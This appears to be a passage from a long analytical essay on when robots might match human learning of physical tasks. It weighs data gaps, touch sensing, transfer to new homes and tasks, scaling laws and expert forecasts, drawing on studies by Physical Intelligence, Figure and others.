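If trials take up half of a project's time and AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the project's speed.

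One reply is that robots can practise in simulation, where a computer runs thousands of attempts at once. This works well for backflips but less well for contact with objects. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots trained this way to blind gymnasts, who perform a routine perfectly until something unexpected, such as a kerb or a child, is in the way. Learned world models can make simulations more realistic, but they work poorly in situations outside their training data.

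Another reply is to use many robots at once. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding AIs do robotics research on real robots. People first helped set up programs that judged each attempt and put the objects back. The AIs then read research papers, changed the training code and tested the results on their own. They took about five hours to master pushing a T-shaped block into position with one robot, and about two hours with eight. If a fleet speeds up the trials in the example above by the same factor of 2.5, the whole project goes four times as fast instead of 1.8 times.

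But eight robots gave much less than eight times the speed of one, partly because the AIs spent more time reading about each other's results. The amount of text they processed also grew faster than the number of robots. When the AIs wrote control programs instead of training networks, all three solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on real robots. The reported 99% success rates allow for eight retries, so a policy that fails more than half of its individual tries could still reach 99%.

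A better reply is that AIs doing the research may find methods that need fewer trials. People learn to fold a shirt in a handful of attempts, so it is physically possible to learn the task without hundreds. If better methods cut the time spent on trials from half of the project's original length to a tenth, and everything else went ten times as fast, the project would take about 15% as long. Nobody knows whether AI will find such methods, but the argument depends more on that than on exactly when AI takes over research.

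### Cheaper robots and more data

Large fleets are practical only if robots are cheap, and prices have fallen steeply. Ludovic Righetti of New York University paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs about $50,000. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, a drop of 72%, or about 47% a year. Part of that drop may come from customers choosing smaller models, since the average covers all the humanoids the company sold. Robot makers also benefit from improvements that other industries paid for, in motors for consumer drones and batteries for electric cars.

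Companies can also collect data without robots. Sunday records people's movements with sensor gloves that cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The humanoid maker Figure pays people to film their daily activities, and in four months it received over 16 million videos from 108 countries. By October 2026, it was receiving 30 minutes of new video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Each day's video is comparable in length to the tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations that Amin and colleagues used to train their laundry model. But an hour of video is less useful than an hour of demonstrations because it doesn't record the forces or joint movements a robot would need.

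One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube adds videos. At $50,000 each, the robots would cost $500 million, about half of what Figure plans to spend on data and computing within a year. Putting them to work may be harder. The whole industry made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Levine's flywheel depends on customers who keep robots because they do useful work, but more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection.

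## The case that it will take longer than a decade

Levine's flywheel can also stall, because as long as few robots do useful work, they produce little of the data that could make robots useful. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, agrees with Levine that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He doubts it will happen soon, because most of the data doesn't exist yet.

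### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything that goes into training a large vision-language model. We can get close to this figure with text alone:

1. Suppose a model trains on 12 trillion words, a realistic amount for a large language model.
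2. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes 50 billion minutes, or 833 million hours.
3. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a person who never slept would need some 95,000 years.

When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported robot dataset contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that pace, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

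The pace of data collection has already changed. Amin and colleagues' laundry robot was trained on tens of thousands of hours of data, which is at least two years, and DYNA-2 was trained on a million hours, or 114 years. The table shows how long various sources would take to supply 100,000 years of data if an hour from each were as useful as an hour of teleoperation. The number of humanoids is the market researcher IDC's count for 2025, reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026).

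| Source | Years of data per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi's sorting machines, average over four years | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| Figure's videos of people, at the October 2026 rate | 1,800 | 56 years |
| All 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, recording eight hours a day | 6,000 | 17 years |
| 10,000 simulated robots running day and night | 10,000 | 10 years |
| A million robots recording eight hours a day | 333,000 | less than 4 months |

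Growth would shorten these times further. If Figure's intake doubled every year, the company would collect 100,000 years of data in under six years. If an hour of video were worth only a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, collecting the equivalent amount would take about nine years, but by then it would need nearly three million people filming themselves for eight hours a day.

Goldberg also argues that the plentiful data is of the wrong kind, which is a more serious problem than the size of the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but working out precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image is very hard, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. To simulate the handling of objects, engineers have to get friction and tiny deformations right, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The last row of the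 table has a different weakness, because nobody will buy a million robots before they are useful.

The comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and nobody knows whether they do. Robot models already start from networks trained on text and images, so they don't have to learn everything from robot data. A four-year-old can already use a spoon and open doors with only four years of experience, a 25,000th of Goldberg's 100,000 years. If robots needed 1,000 years of data, Figure would have enough video in under seven months. The gap is therefore a good reason to distrust very early dates, but it can't be used to estimate a later one.

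Goldberg proposes to close the gap with "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide a job into modules, such as finding a parcel and planning the arm's path to it, and use geometry and physics wherever these are reliable. They can then test and repair each module separately. A robot built this way is good enough to sell for one narrow job, and its work produces data for related jobs. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person's help when they do, but they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data. This data helped the company move from sorting to stacking.

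This is Levine's flywheel, started in a different way. Data collection would also have to speed up enormously. If Ambi's collection doubled every year from its average of 5.5 years of data per year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 14 years. If it tripled every year, it would take less than ten. Parcels are also much less varied than the contents of a kitchen. Roboticists disagree about the proposal. According to The Robot Report, a second *Science Robotics* article, by researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, summarises their debate over data and conventional engineering.

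### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robot companies are also neglecting the sense of touch. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises Figure and Tesla for planning to teach robots manual skills from videos of people.

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond for as long as the pressure lasts and others only when it changes. The main types measure different things:

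- Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, from which we recognise shapes and textures.
- Meissner corpuscles respond to the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip.
- Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and pick up vibrations from further away, such as a rumbling in the ground.
- Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin.

Other sensors measure how far each muscle has stretched and how much tension is in its tendon. A video contains none of this. When someone picks up an egg, their fingers are in nearly the same place whether they squeeze it gently or almost hard enough to break it.

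Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with it once she has one, and takes four times as long.

Brooks argues that learning worked so well in speech recognition, image labelling and language models because engineers had first put the data into a suitable form, even though these systems seem to learn from raw data. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands, a technique that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. In *Five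 new technology predictions for the next decade*, published in March 2025, about six months before the essay, he had already predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

Brooks has a stake in this too. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would want those if humanoids are about to take over.

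Brooks's essay cited Holson's list of household tasks to show how much dexterity robots lacked. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots did most of those tasks without force sensors, including one of Brooks's two examples, cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Cameras can evidently replace touch in more tasks than Brooks suggested.

However, the company trained its robots on teleoperation, not on videos of people. The recorded commands came from the same gripper that would later do the work, so the policy could learn which command bends a butter knife by the right amount without measuring force. The criticism of Figure and Tesla therefore still applies. The company's robots were also slow and finished only about half of their attempts. The woman with numb fingertips did light her match, but her difficulties suggest that a robot without touch may be able to do many tasks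 but will do them slowly and fail more often. Both speed and reliability matter for matching people.

Cameras also can't guide a robot's hand in places they can't see. A reader of the essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and that factory workers often have to reach into places they can't look into, as we all do when we feel for keys in a bag.

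Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, has since confirmed part of the argument. In August 2026, he described a robot that seems to have almost grasped an object but can't correct the last small error because it lacks tactile feedback. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) quotes him as calling this the biggest bottleneck in the field. The sensors may not be far off. According to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, some companies have fitted thousands of them into a single robotic fingertip, but none of these sensors survive heavy use.

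### Whether methods for language suit movement

Goldberg and Brooks want more and better data. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the companies building humanoids are using the wrong method. At Davos in January 2026, he said that none of them has any idea how to make the robots smart enough to be useful. According to Fortune (2026), he explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy". These models can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

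Text is easier to predict than camera images. A language model chooses the next piece of text from a list of roughly 50,000, so it can give every option a probability. Nobody could list every possible next camera image, because there are far too many. Most of the detail in an image is also irrelevant to the robot's task. A robot clearing a table needs to predict that a glass will tip over if bumped, but not where every drop will land.

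Yann LeCun considers vision-language-action models inadequate as well, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He wants robots to learn world models that understand the physical world the way a child or an animal does, so that they can plan by predicting the results of their actions. He left Meta to found a company that builds these models. Its first funding round was a reported $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

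Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, reaches a similar conclusion based on hardware. He says it is easy to make a robot that looks like a person and far harder to make one that moves like a person. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he calls the idea that more training data will solve the problem "fundamentally flawed". He expects it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes.

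LeCun's objection applies better to language models than to current robot policies. The laundry robot's policy outputs continuous joint positions instead of choosing movements from a list. Eight months after the Davos talk, GPT-6 Astra, a general model of the kind LeCun dismisses, controlled a robot arm without any fine-tuning on robot data. His claim that the approach leads nowhere is now hard to defend. But Astra was slow and poor at precise movements, so he may still be right that such models won't be enough by themselves.

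Hurst's prediction of ten years is hard to check because he doesn't define useful work. Sunday's robots already fold laundry for customers, which is useful, but that is much less than running a household.

The sceptics' point about method is stronger for jobs that take hours. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work, by compressing what it has seen into text. Someone who assembles kitchen cabinets has to remember after lunch which screws were left loose that morning. Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried, because he expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning while robotics companies concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. According to the article, long-term planning probably can't be separated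 so neatly from short tasks. For example, a worker who finds while fitting the first cabinet that the wall is crooked will change the plan for all the others.

### From demonstration to product

Waymo's cars drove on public roads in 2009, but the company didn't sell rides widely until about 15 years later. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks traces self-driving cars back to a talk he attended in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. When he took a Waymo home in San Francisco in 2026, it dropped him off in the wrong place.

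Self-driving cars still depend on people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks lists agents who take passengers' calls, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. In May 2026, Waymo pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents. If household robots took as long as self-driving cars, counting from Physical Intelligence's demonstrations in December 2025, they would be widely available around 2040.

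The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic for slow household robots in one important way, because their mistakes do less harm. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car does better takes about 300 million miles without a death, or 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour. Showing that a laundry robot fails in fewer than 1% of folds takes 17 hours. A laundry robot that is unsure can also stop and wait for help, which a car on a freeway can't safely do.

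The mobile robots from Brooks's own company are a good counterexample. They work in warehouses across North America without remote operators. If one gets in the way, a worker grabs its handlebar and moves it.

In other ways, homes are harder than roads. Waymo had to learn one task, while a household has hundreds, and there are no equivalents of traffic rules for where people leave their things. Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expects no such product before 2030, and no affordable one before 2035. Some household tasks are also as dangerous as driving. A robot that helps an old person out of the bath can't let go when it is unsure, and Brooks says nobody has shown a robot that can do even one such task repeatedly.

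The lag therefore probably depends on the task. It could be a few years for folding and tidying, and 15 years or more for cooking with hot oil or lifting people. Part of Waymo's delay came after its cars could drive, while the company expanded from city to city. That part doesn't count against an early date, because robots could reach human-level learning before they are on sale anywhere. The years spent on rare failures do count, since matching a person includes being as reliable.

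### Cautious builders

Some people who sell robots agree with the sceptics, and they gain little from saying so, unlike the founders who predict early dates. Jacobs quotes several of them in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead of reality*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, thinks robots can feasibly move boxes in a controlled setting, but that a robot butler is out of reach because current systems are too unreliable for complex jobs. Nicolaus Radford, who runs Persona AI, is developing a welding robot for a shipbuilder and thinks help in the home is far beyond what robots can do today. Both sell to industry, so they lose nothing if home robots take longer.

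At the conference where Wang Xiaogang spoke of two years, Shao Hao, chief expert at the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab, said a breakthrough could take closer to a decade. CNA reports that he cited the difficulty of collecting enough cheap training data, which is also Goldberg's objection.

Wang Xingxing of Unitree is harder to classify because he has changed his forecast twice. In August 2025, he expected a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within five years at the latest. A year later he widened this to two to ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). He also admitted that Unitree's robots need retraining for every new task, a problem that human-level learning would solve. In October 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6, Wang said that the moment could come within a year or two and that his biggest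 mistake had been "not believing in AI enough", according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

His range of two to ten years is therefore out of date. He was also forecasting when robots would complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, not when they would learn as well as people. Robots that failed completely in the other settings could meet that threshold while succeeding only about 64% of the time overall. The threshold also doesn't account for how much practice the robots needed beforehand.

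Several other objections have little to do with learning. Shen Dou, an executive at Baidu, worries that robots' bodies are not stable and durable enough. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says that only about $20 of every $100 a company spends on deploying robots pays for the machine, and the rest goes to things like the systems that protect people from it. The research firm Gartner lists battery life and cost among its reasons for expecting fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production by 2028. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is eight times as heavy, and its motors need correspondingly more energy to keep it upright. If it falls, that energy goes into its flailing legs.

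A robot with all these problems could still learn as well as a person, even if it stood on a fixed base, plugged into a wall socket and cost a million dollars. But the problems would slow learning indirectly, because robots too expensive or too dangerous to sell stay in the laboratory, where a few hundred machines collect data instead of a million.

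## Do learned skills carry over to new places, objects and tasks?

Optimists and sceptics disagree about dates mostly because they expect different amounts of transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. If a robot that has practised in 100 kitchens can clean any kitchen, every hour of data helps in millions of homes, and Goldberg's data gap matters much less. If it needs new demonstrations in every kitchen, Levine's flywheel stalls, because the robot needs about as much teaching for each new customer as for the last. Transfer also lets people learn a new chore from a couple of demonstrations, because they already know how to grip, pour and open things.

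### Which tasks robots could do in early 2026

In their February 2026 assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot at each of 14 tasks and sorted the tasks into five categories.

| Category | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
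| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a few places or with a narrow scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating under water |

They found that companies rarely demonstrate that learned skills transfer, and they advise against assuming so unless a test shows it. For example, when Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned to open that particular lock.

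Warehouse picking is a partial exception. Amazon's robot Vulcan handles anything from books to bags of sweets, so its skill carries over to new objects. But the movement is always much the same, people stay out of the area, and the robot calls for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time.

Laundry requires more transfer because both the garments and the homes vary. One of Physical Intelligence's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and Dyna's robot has folded clothes in an office lobby and a car park. Physical Intelligence's success rate fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items such as jeans. Sunday's test in unfamiliar homes, where 99.1% of folds succeeded, is stronger evidence that folding can transfer.

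For cooking, Rivière and Denain set a standard close to human-level learning. The robot has to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. If it can make spaghetti bolognese, for instance, it should quickly learn carbonara. No robot had attempted this. Mistakes are also harder to fix in cooking than in folding, where a robot can refold the towel.

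The furniture task requires a robot to build a model it hasn't trained on. In the closest demonstration, a robot at UC Berkeley positioned planks while a person drove in the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

### Familiar chores in new homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could tidy homes it had never seen. Physical Intelligence had recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. The model learned from these recordings, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other robots, laboratory recordings and the web.

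Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each result is an average over ten attempts. The researchers report consistent success, but they gave partial credit, so a robot that never finished the job because it always left one of four plates on the table would still score about 75%.

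Unfamiliar drawer handles caused some of the failures, and a few cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. Sometimes the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe up, or the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues tested how much the variety of homes matters by training versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version used the same number of different examples, so only the variety of locations changed. In mock homes absent from the training data, performance on four chores generally improved with the number of locations.

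They also trained a version on data from the test homes, and it did about as well as the version trained in 104 locations. For these chores, an unfamiliar home was hardly a disadvantage once the robot had trained in about 100 others. This supports the optimists, but it also means that training in more homes won't by itself eliminate the remaining failures, because robots trained in the test homes failed about as often.

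A version trained only on data from the 104 locations, without the other data sources, did much worse. In a separate test with unfamiliar kinds of objects, the full model went for the requested object 94% of the time. According to Physical Intelligence, the rate fell to 33% when the model was trained without the recordings of stationary robot arms in other homes.

### New combinations of known skills

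Doing a new task is harder than doing a familiar one in a new place. In 2026, Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.7 on new tasks. The model can follow detailed instructions and use generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. In the best-known test, the robot had to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in and close the air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of this task.

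Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers recorded the instructions from several coached attempts and used them to train a second network to give the instructions in the person's place. The robot then did the task by itself about as well as it had with coaching, and nobody had steered its arms at any point.

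The coaching had to be good, however. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher who says an early air fryer experiment had a 5% success rate. The team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task, and the rate rose to 95%. People also learn better from clear explanations, but few adults would fail this often because of poor wording.

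How new the task was is also debatable. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and related recordings of another robot arm in a public dataset. The company acknowledges that nobody can say for certain what is "unseen" in such a large collection, but argues that the practical benefit is the same because the user can ask for a task without collecting data for it.

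That reply is good for customers but less useful to forecasters. If a robot succeeds because its training data includes a few related recordings, it will probably do worse on tasks that have less in common with them. The company reports success rates that are often above 90% on tasks from the training data, but 60–80% on new tasks and on known tasks with a new type of robot.

The paper's text doesn't include the number of attempts the robot made, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are. In its shirt-folding comparison, ten experienced teleoperators made three attempts each with industrial arms they had never used for folding, and both they and the model succeeded about 80% of the time. With only 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the teleoperators' success rate is 61% to 92%, so the match may be less close than it looks.

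The model's training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but it could also put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub when told to. To move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the recorded task, it needed the generated pictures.

### Figure's test in thirty homes

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its model Helix 2.5 on a humanoid robot. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure's previous model had relied on data from the places where the robot would later work.

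Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and it used an AI model, with human review, to check that none of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in the data for the three tasks. For each task, the robot used the same fixed version of the network in every home. Partly completed attempts counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person had to step in for safety. To tidy a room, for example, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.

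Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 61%. But the robot made an average of 14 attempts per home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery duvet could have caused several attempts in the same home to fail, so the real uncertainty is larger.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes the robot look clumsier than it is. If it succeeds with each toy 96% of the time, it will pick up all 14 in only 56% of attempts. Figure's result therefore isn't necessarily worse than the higher scores in *π0.5*, which gives partial credit. A failed attempt could be anything from one missed toy to a dangerous movement, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between them.

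Outsiders can't check the success rate from the video Figure published, which runs about four hours. It could cover all 420 attempts only if they averaged 34 seconds, but the robot needed more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robot on all three tasks elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In this respect, the test is closer to the test in *π0.5* than to the air fryer experiment, but it is stricter than the *π0.5* test and covers ten times as many real homes.

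The test also shows that training on videos of people can help. Helix 2.5 first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people's daily activities, and then from the data for the three tasks. An identical network trained only on the task data succeeded just 8–9% of the time. This is evidence against Brooks's view that robots can't learn manual skills from such videos, although handling towels and pillows requires much less dexterity than lighting a match.

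The comparison exaggerates the advantage over current practice, because most companies don't start from an untrained network. Figure's previous model, for example, started from a network trained on images and text. A comparison with that kind of network would show whether videos of people are better preparation, but Infobae doesn't report one.

### Data scaling laws

If success improves with data in a regular way, we can estimate how much data a robot needs to reach a given level. Researchers often describe such improvement with a power law:

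E = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here E is the failure rate and N is the amount of data, which could be the number of hours or of different homes. The number a sets the starting level, and b determines how quickly failures become rarer. To find out how many times more data halves the failure rate, we replace N with kN and E with E/2:

a × (kN)⁻ᵇ = ½ × a × N⁻ᵇ

k = 2^(1/b)

The table shows the result for three values of b, along with the data needed to reduce a 44% failure rate, like Helix 2.5's, to 1%.

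| b | To halve the failure rate | To go from 44% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the data | 44 times the data |
| 0.5 | 4 times | about 1,900 times |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about 300,000 times |

Holson told Scientific American that each step needs ten times as much data. If a "step" means halving the failure rate, that would put b at about 0.3. But Holson may have meant a step such as going from one table to any table in the house.

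Either way, the hours of demonstrations needed grow quickly. If a task takes eight hours in one setting, three such steps raise that to 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. No company can afford this for every chore, but it might be affordable if most of the data for one chore also helped with the next.

The studies before 2025 mostly concerned simple skills. Black and colleagues cite several, including Lin, Hu and colleagues' *Data scaling laws in imitation learning for robotic manipulation* (2024), as evidence that skills such as opening a drawer carry over if robots collect data in more places. They doubted that this approach would be practical for long tasks such as cleaning a kitchen. Their own results partly confirm this, since data from more places helped with long tasks only when combined with the other data sources.

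More recent results show that how much an hour of data helps depends on what it contains and how it is labeled. Physical Intelligence found that removing the most varied 20% of its robot data made the model much worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. In another experiment, adding lower-quality demonstrations of folding could make a model worse, but when each recording had labels for its speed and quality, the model kept improving as the dataset grew.

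Figure has a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that performance improved consistently as the amount of Index data increased. Fox doesn't give the exponent b, and Black and colleagues didn't fit a power law to their results, so we can't tell from either source which row of the table is realistic.

Even a known exponent would give reliable predictions only if future data were as varied as past data. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 116 different environments per 1,000 hours of video. Physical Intelligence collected 400 hours of data in about 100 homes, or about 250 environments per 1,000 hours. Figure's collection is far larger, but if both companies count environments the same way, it is less than half as varied per hour.

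Better methods can also bring the failure rate below the curve. With the same amount of task data, learning from Index first reduced the failure rate from about 91% to 44%. If b were 0.3, the same reduction without Index would have taken more than ten times as much task data. The videos aren't free, but Figure can reuse them for every task.

### How quickly robots learn a new task

The amount of teaching a robot needs varies enormously from task to task.

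| Task | Teaching for this task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lacing a shoe, easy version (Google DeepMind) | 2,000 demonstrations | 70% |
| Lacing a shoe, messy version (Google DeepMind) | 3,000 demonstrations | 40% |
| Turning a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | 176 demonstrations, about 8 hours | 52% on average over ten tasks |
| Using an air fryer (Physical Intelligence) | Spoken or written instructions only | 5% at first, 95% with a better explanation |

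The shoe-lacing figures are from Rivière and Denain, and the sock figures are from Understanding AI. An adult who had never turned a sock inside out would probably need to see it done once or twice. The robot needed about a hundred times as many demonstrations and still often failed. The difference is much smaller for the air fryer, because a person might also need someone to explain an unfamiliar appliance, though probably not several times.

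This is probably because using the air fryer requires only movements the robot already knows, while turning a sock inside out requires new ones. Robots may therefore be approaching human speed at combining familiar skills but still be far slower than people at learning new ones. The specialised models that copied a task from a single human demonstration in August 2026 are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence without success rates.

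The shirt-folding comparison is one of the few direct measurements of people and a robot in the same situation. It suggests that the model can adapt to a new robot body about as quickly as an expert can adapt to new controls. It doesn't show that the model learns new tasks as quickly as people do, since both already knew how to fold shirts. The people would also have done far better with their own hands.

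Some robots in commercial use still learn very slowly. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a robot made by Galbot took boxes off a shelf and dropped them into a chute. Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product, whereas a new employee would need no extra training to pick up a different box.

Figure's progress is more encouraging. Helix 2.5 needed half as much data per task as the previous model, according to 凤凰网. One halving doesn't establish a trend, but if each new model halved the amount again, a task that now takes 176 demonstrations would take fewer than ten after five more models. The last few demonstrations may be the hardest to do without, however.

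### A test that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet combined the best features of these studies. Figure used many unfamiliar homes but familiar tasks, Physical Intelligence used new tasks but few homes, and both companies tested their own robots. A more decisive test would have outsiders teach robots new tasks in unseen homes, using fewer than ten demonstrations per task. It could work like this:

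1. A company freezes its model and hands over several robots.
2. Independent testers choose 20 household tasks, some that combine familiar skills and some that require new movements, such as tying an unusual knot. They then search the company's training data for close matches and replace any task that has one.
3. In homes the company has never visited, ordinary people teach the robots each task with at most nine demonstrations and a fixed amount of spoken coaching. Volunteers who don't know the task get the same teaching.
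4. The robots and the volunteers attempt each task in 30 other homes. The testers count only complete successes and publish every result.

The tasks must stay secret until the model is frozen, so that companies can't practise for them. Holson published his challenges, and Physical Intelligence's researchers peeled many oranges to prepare. The time for coaching also needs a limit, because coaching can change the result. Testers who gave up after their first explanation of the air fryer would have measured a 5% success rate instead of 95%.

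Testing robots on 20 tasks in each of 30 homes gives 600 attempts. If 95% succeed, the interval for the success rate on those tasks is roughly 93% to 97%. The test gives a much less precise estimate for other tasks. If the robots learn 18 of the 20, the share of similar tasks they could learn might be anywhere from 68% to 99%. With a limited budget, testing 60 tasks in ten homes each would be better.

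If the robots did about as well as the volunteers on nearly all tasks, Goldberg's data gap would no longer be a strong argument for late dates. Sceptics could still point to the cost of the machines and to rare failures, which 600 attempts are too few to measure. If the robots learned the combinations but not the new movements, companies would still have to collect data for each kind of movement, which could take many years. The optimists' case for early dates relies on more data improving transfer, so it would weaken most if models with ten times as much training data still succeeded at only 60–80% of new tasks.

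## How to compare and weight the forecasts

Nobody has run such a test, so anyone who wants a date still has to work with forecasts that range from Levine's 2030 to the AI researchers' 2116. The forecasts differ partly because they refer to different events, use different probabilities and were made at different times. The rest is real disagreement, so the answer depends on how much weight each forecaster gets.

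### The same event, probability and date

The AI researchers' dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL both refer to when the technology is feasible, not when people adopt it, but even specialists confuse the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and checked by people. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. In one place it also uses an easier definition of HLMI from older surveys, under which machines only have to do most professions as well as a typical person. A reader who relied on this review would attribute the 69-year gap to slow adoption, although nobody had asked the respondents about adoption.

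Readers can check forecasts against each other when one event includes another. A robot that learns any physical task as well as a person could also run a household, so human-level robot learning can't be more likely by 2035 than a robot that runs a household. The same reasoning also explains part of the difference between surveys and platforms. Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms such as Metaculus need verifiable criteria, which makes their events narrower and easier, so their dates are probably earlier.

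Forecasts also differ in what their dates mean. A survey median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, but a company founder may name the year that seems most likely. That year usually comes before the median, because a project can run decades late but only a few years early. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, also used a most likely year.

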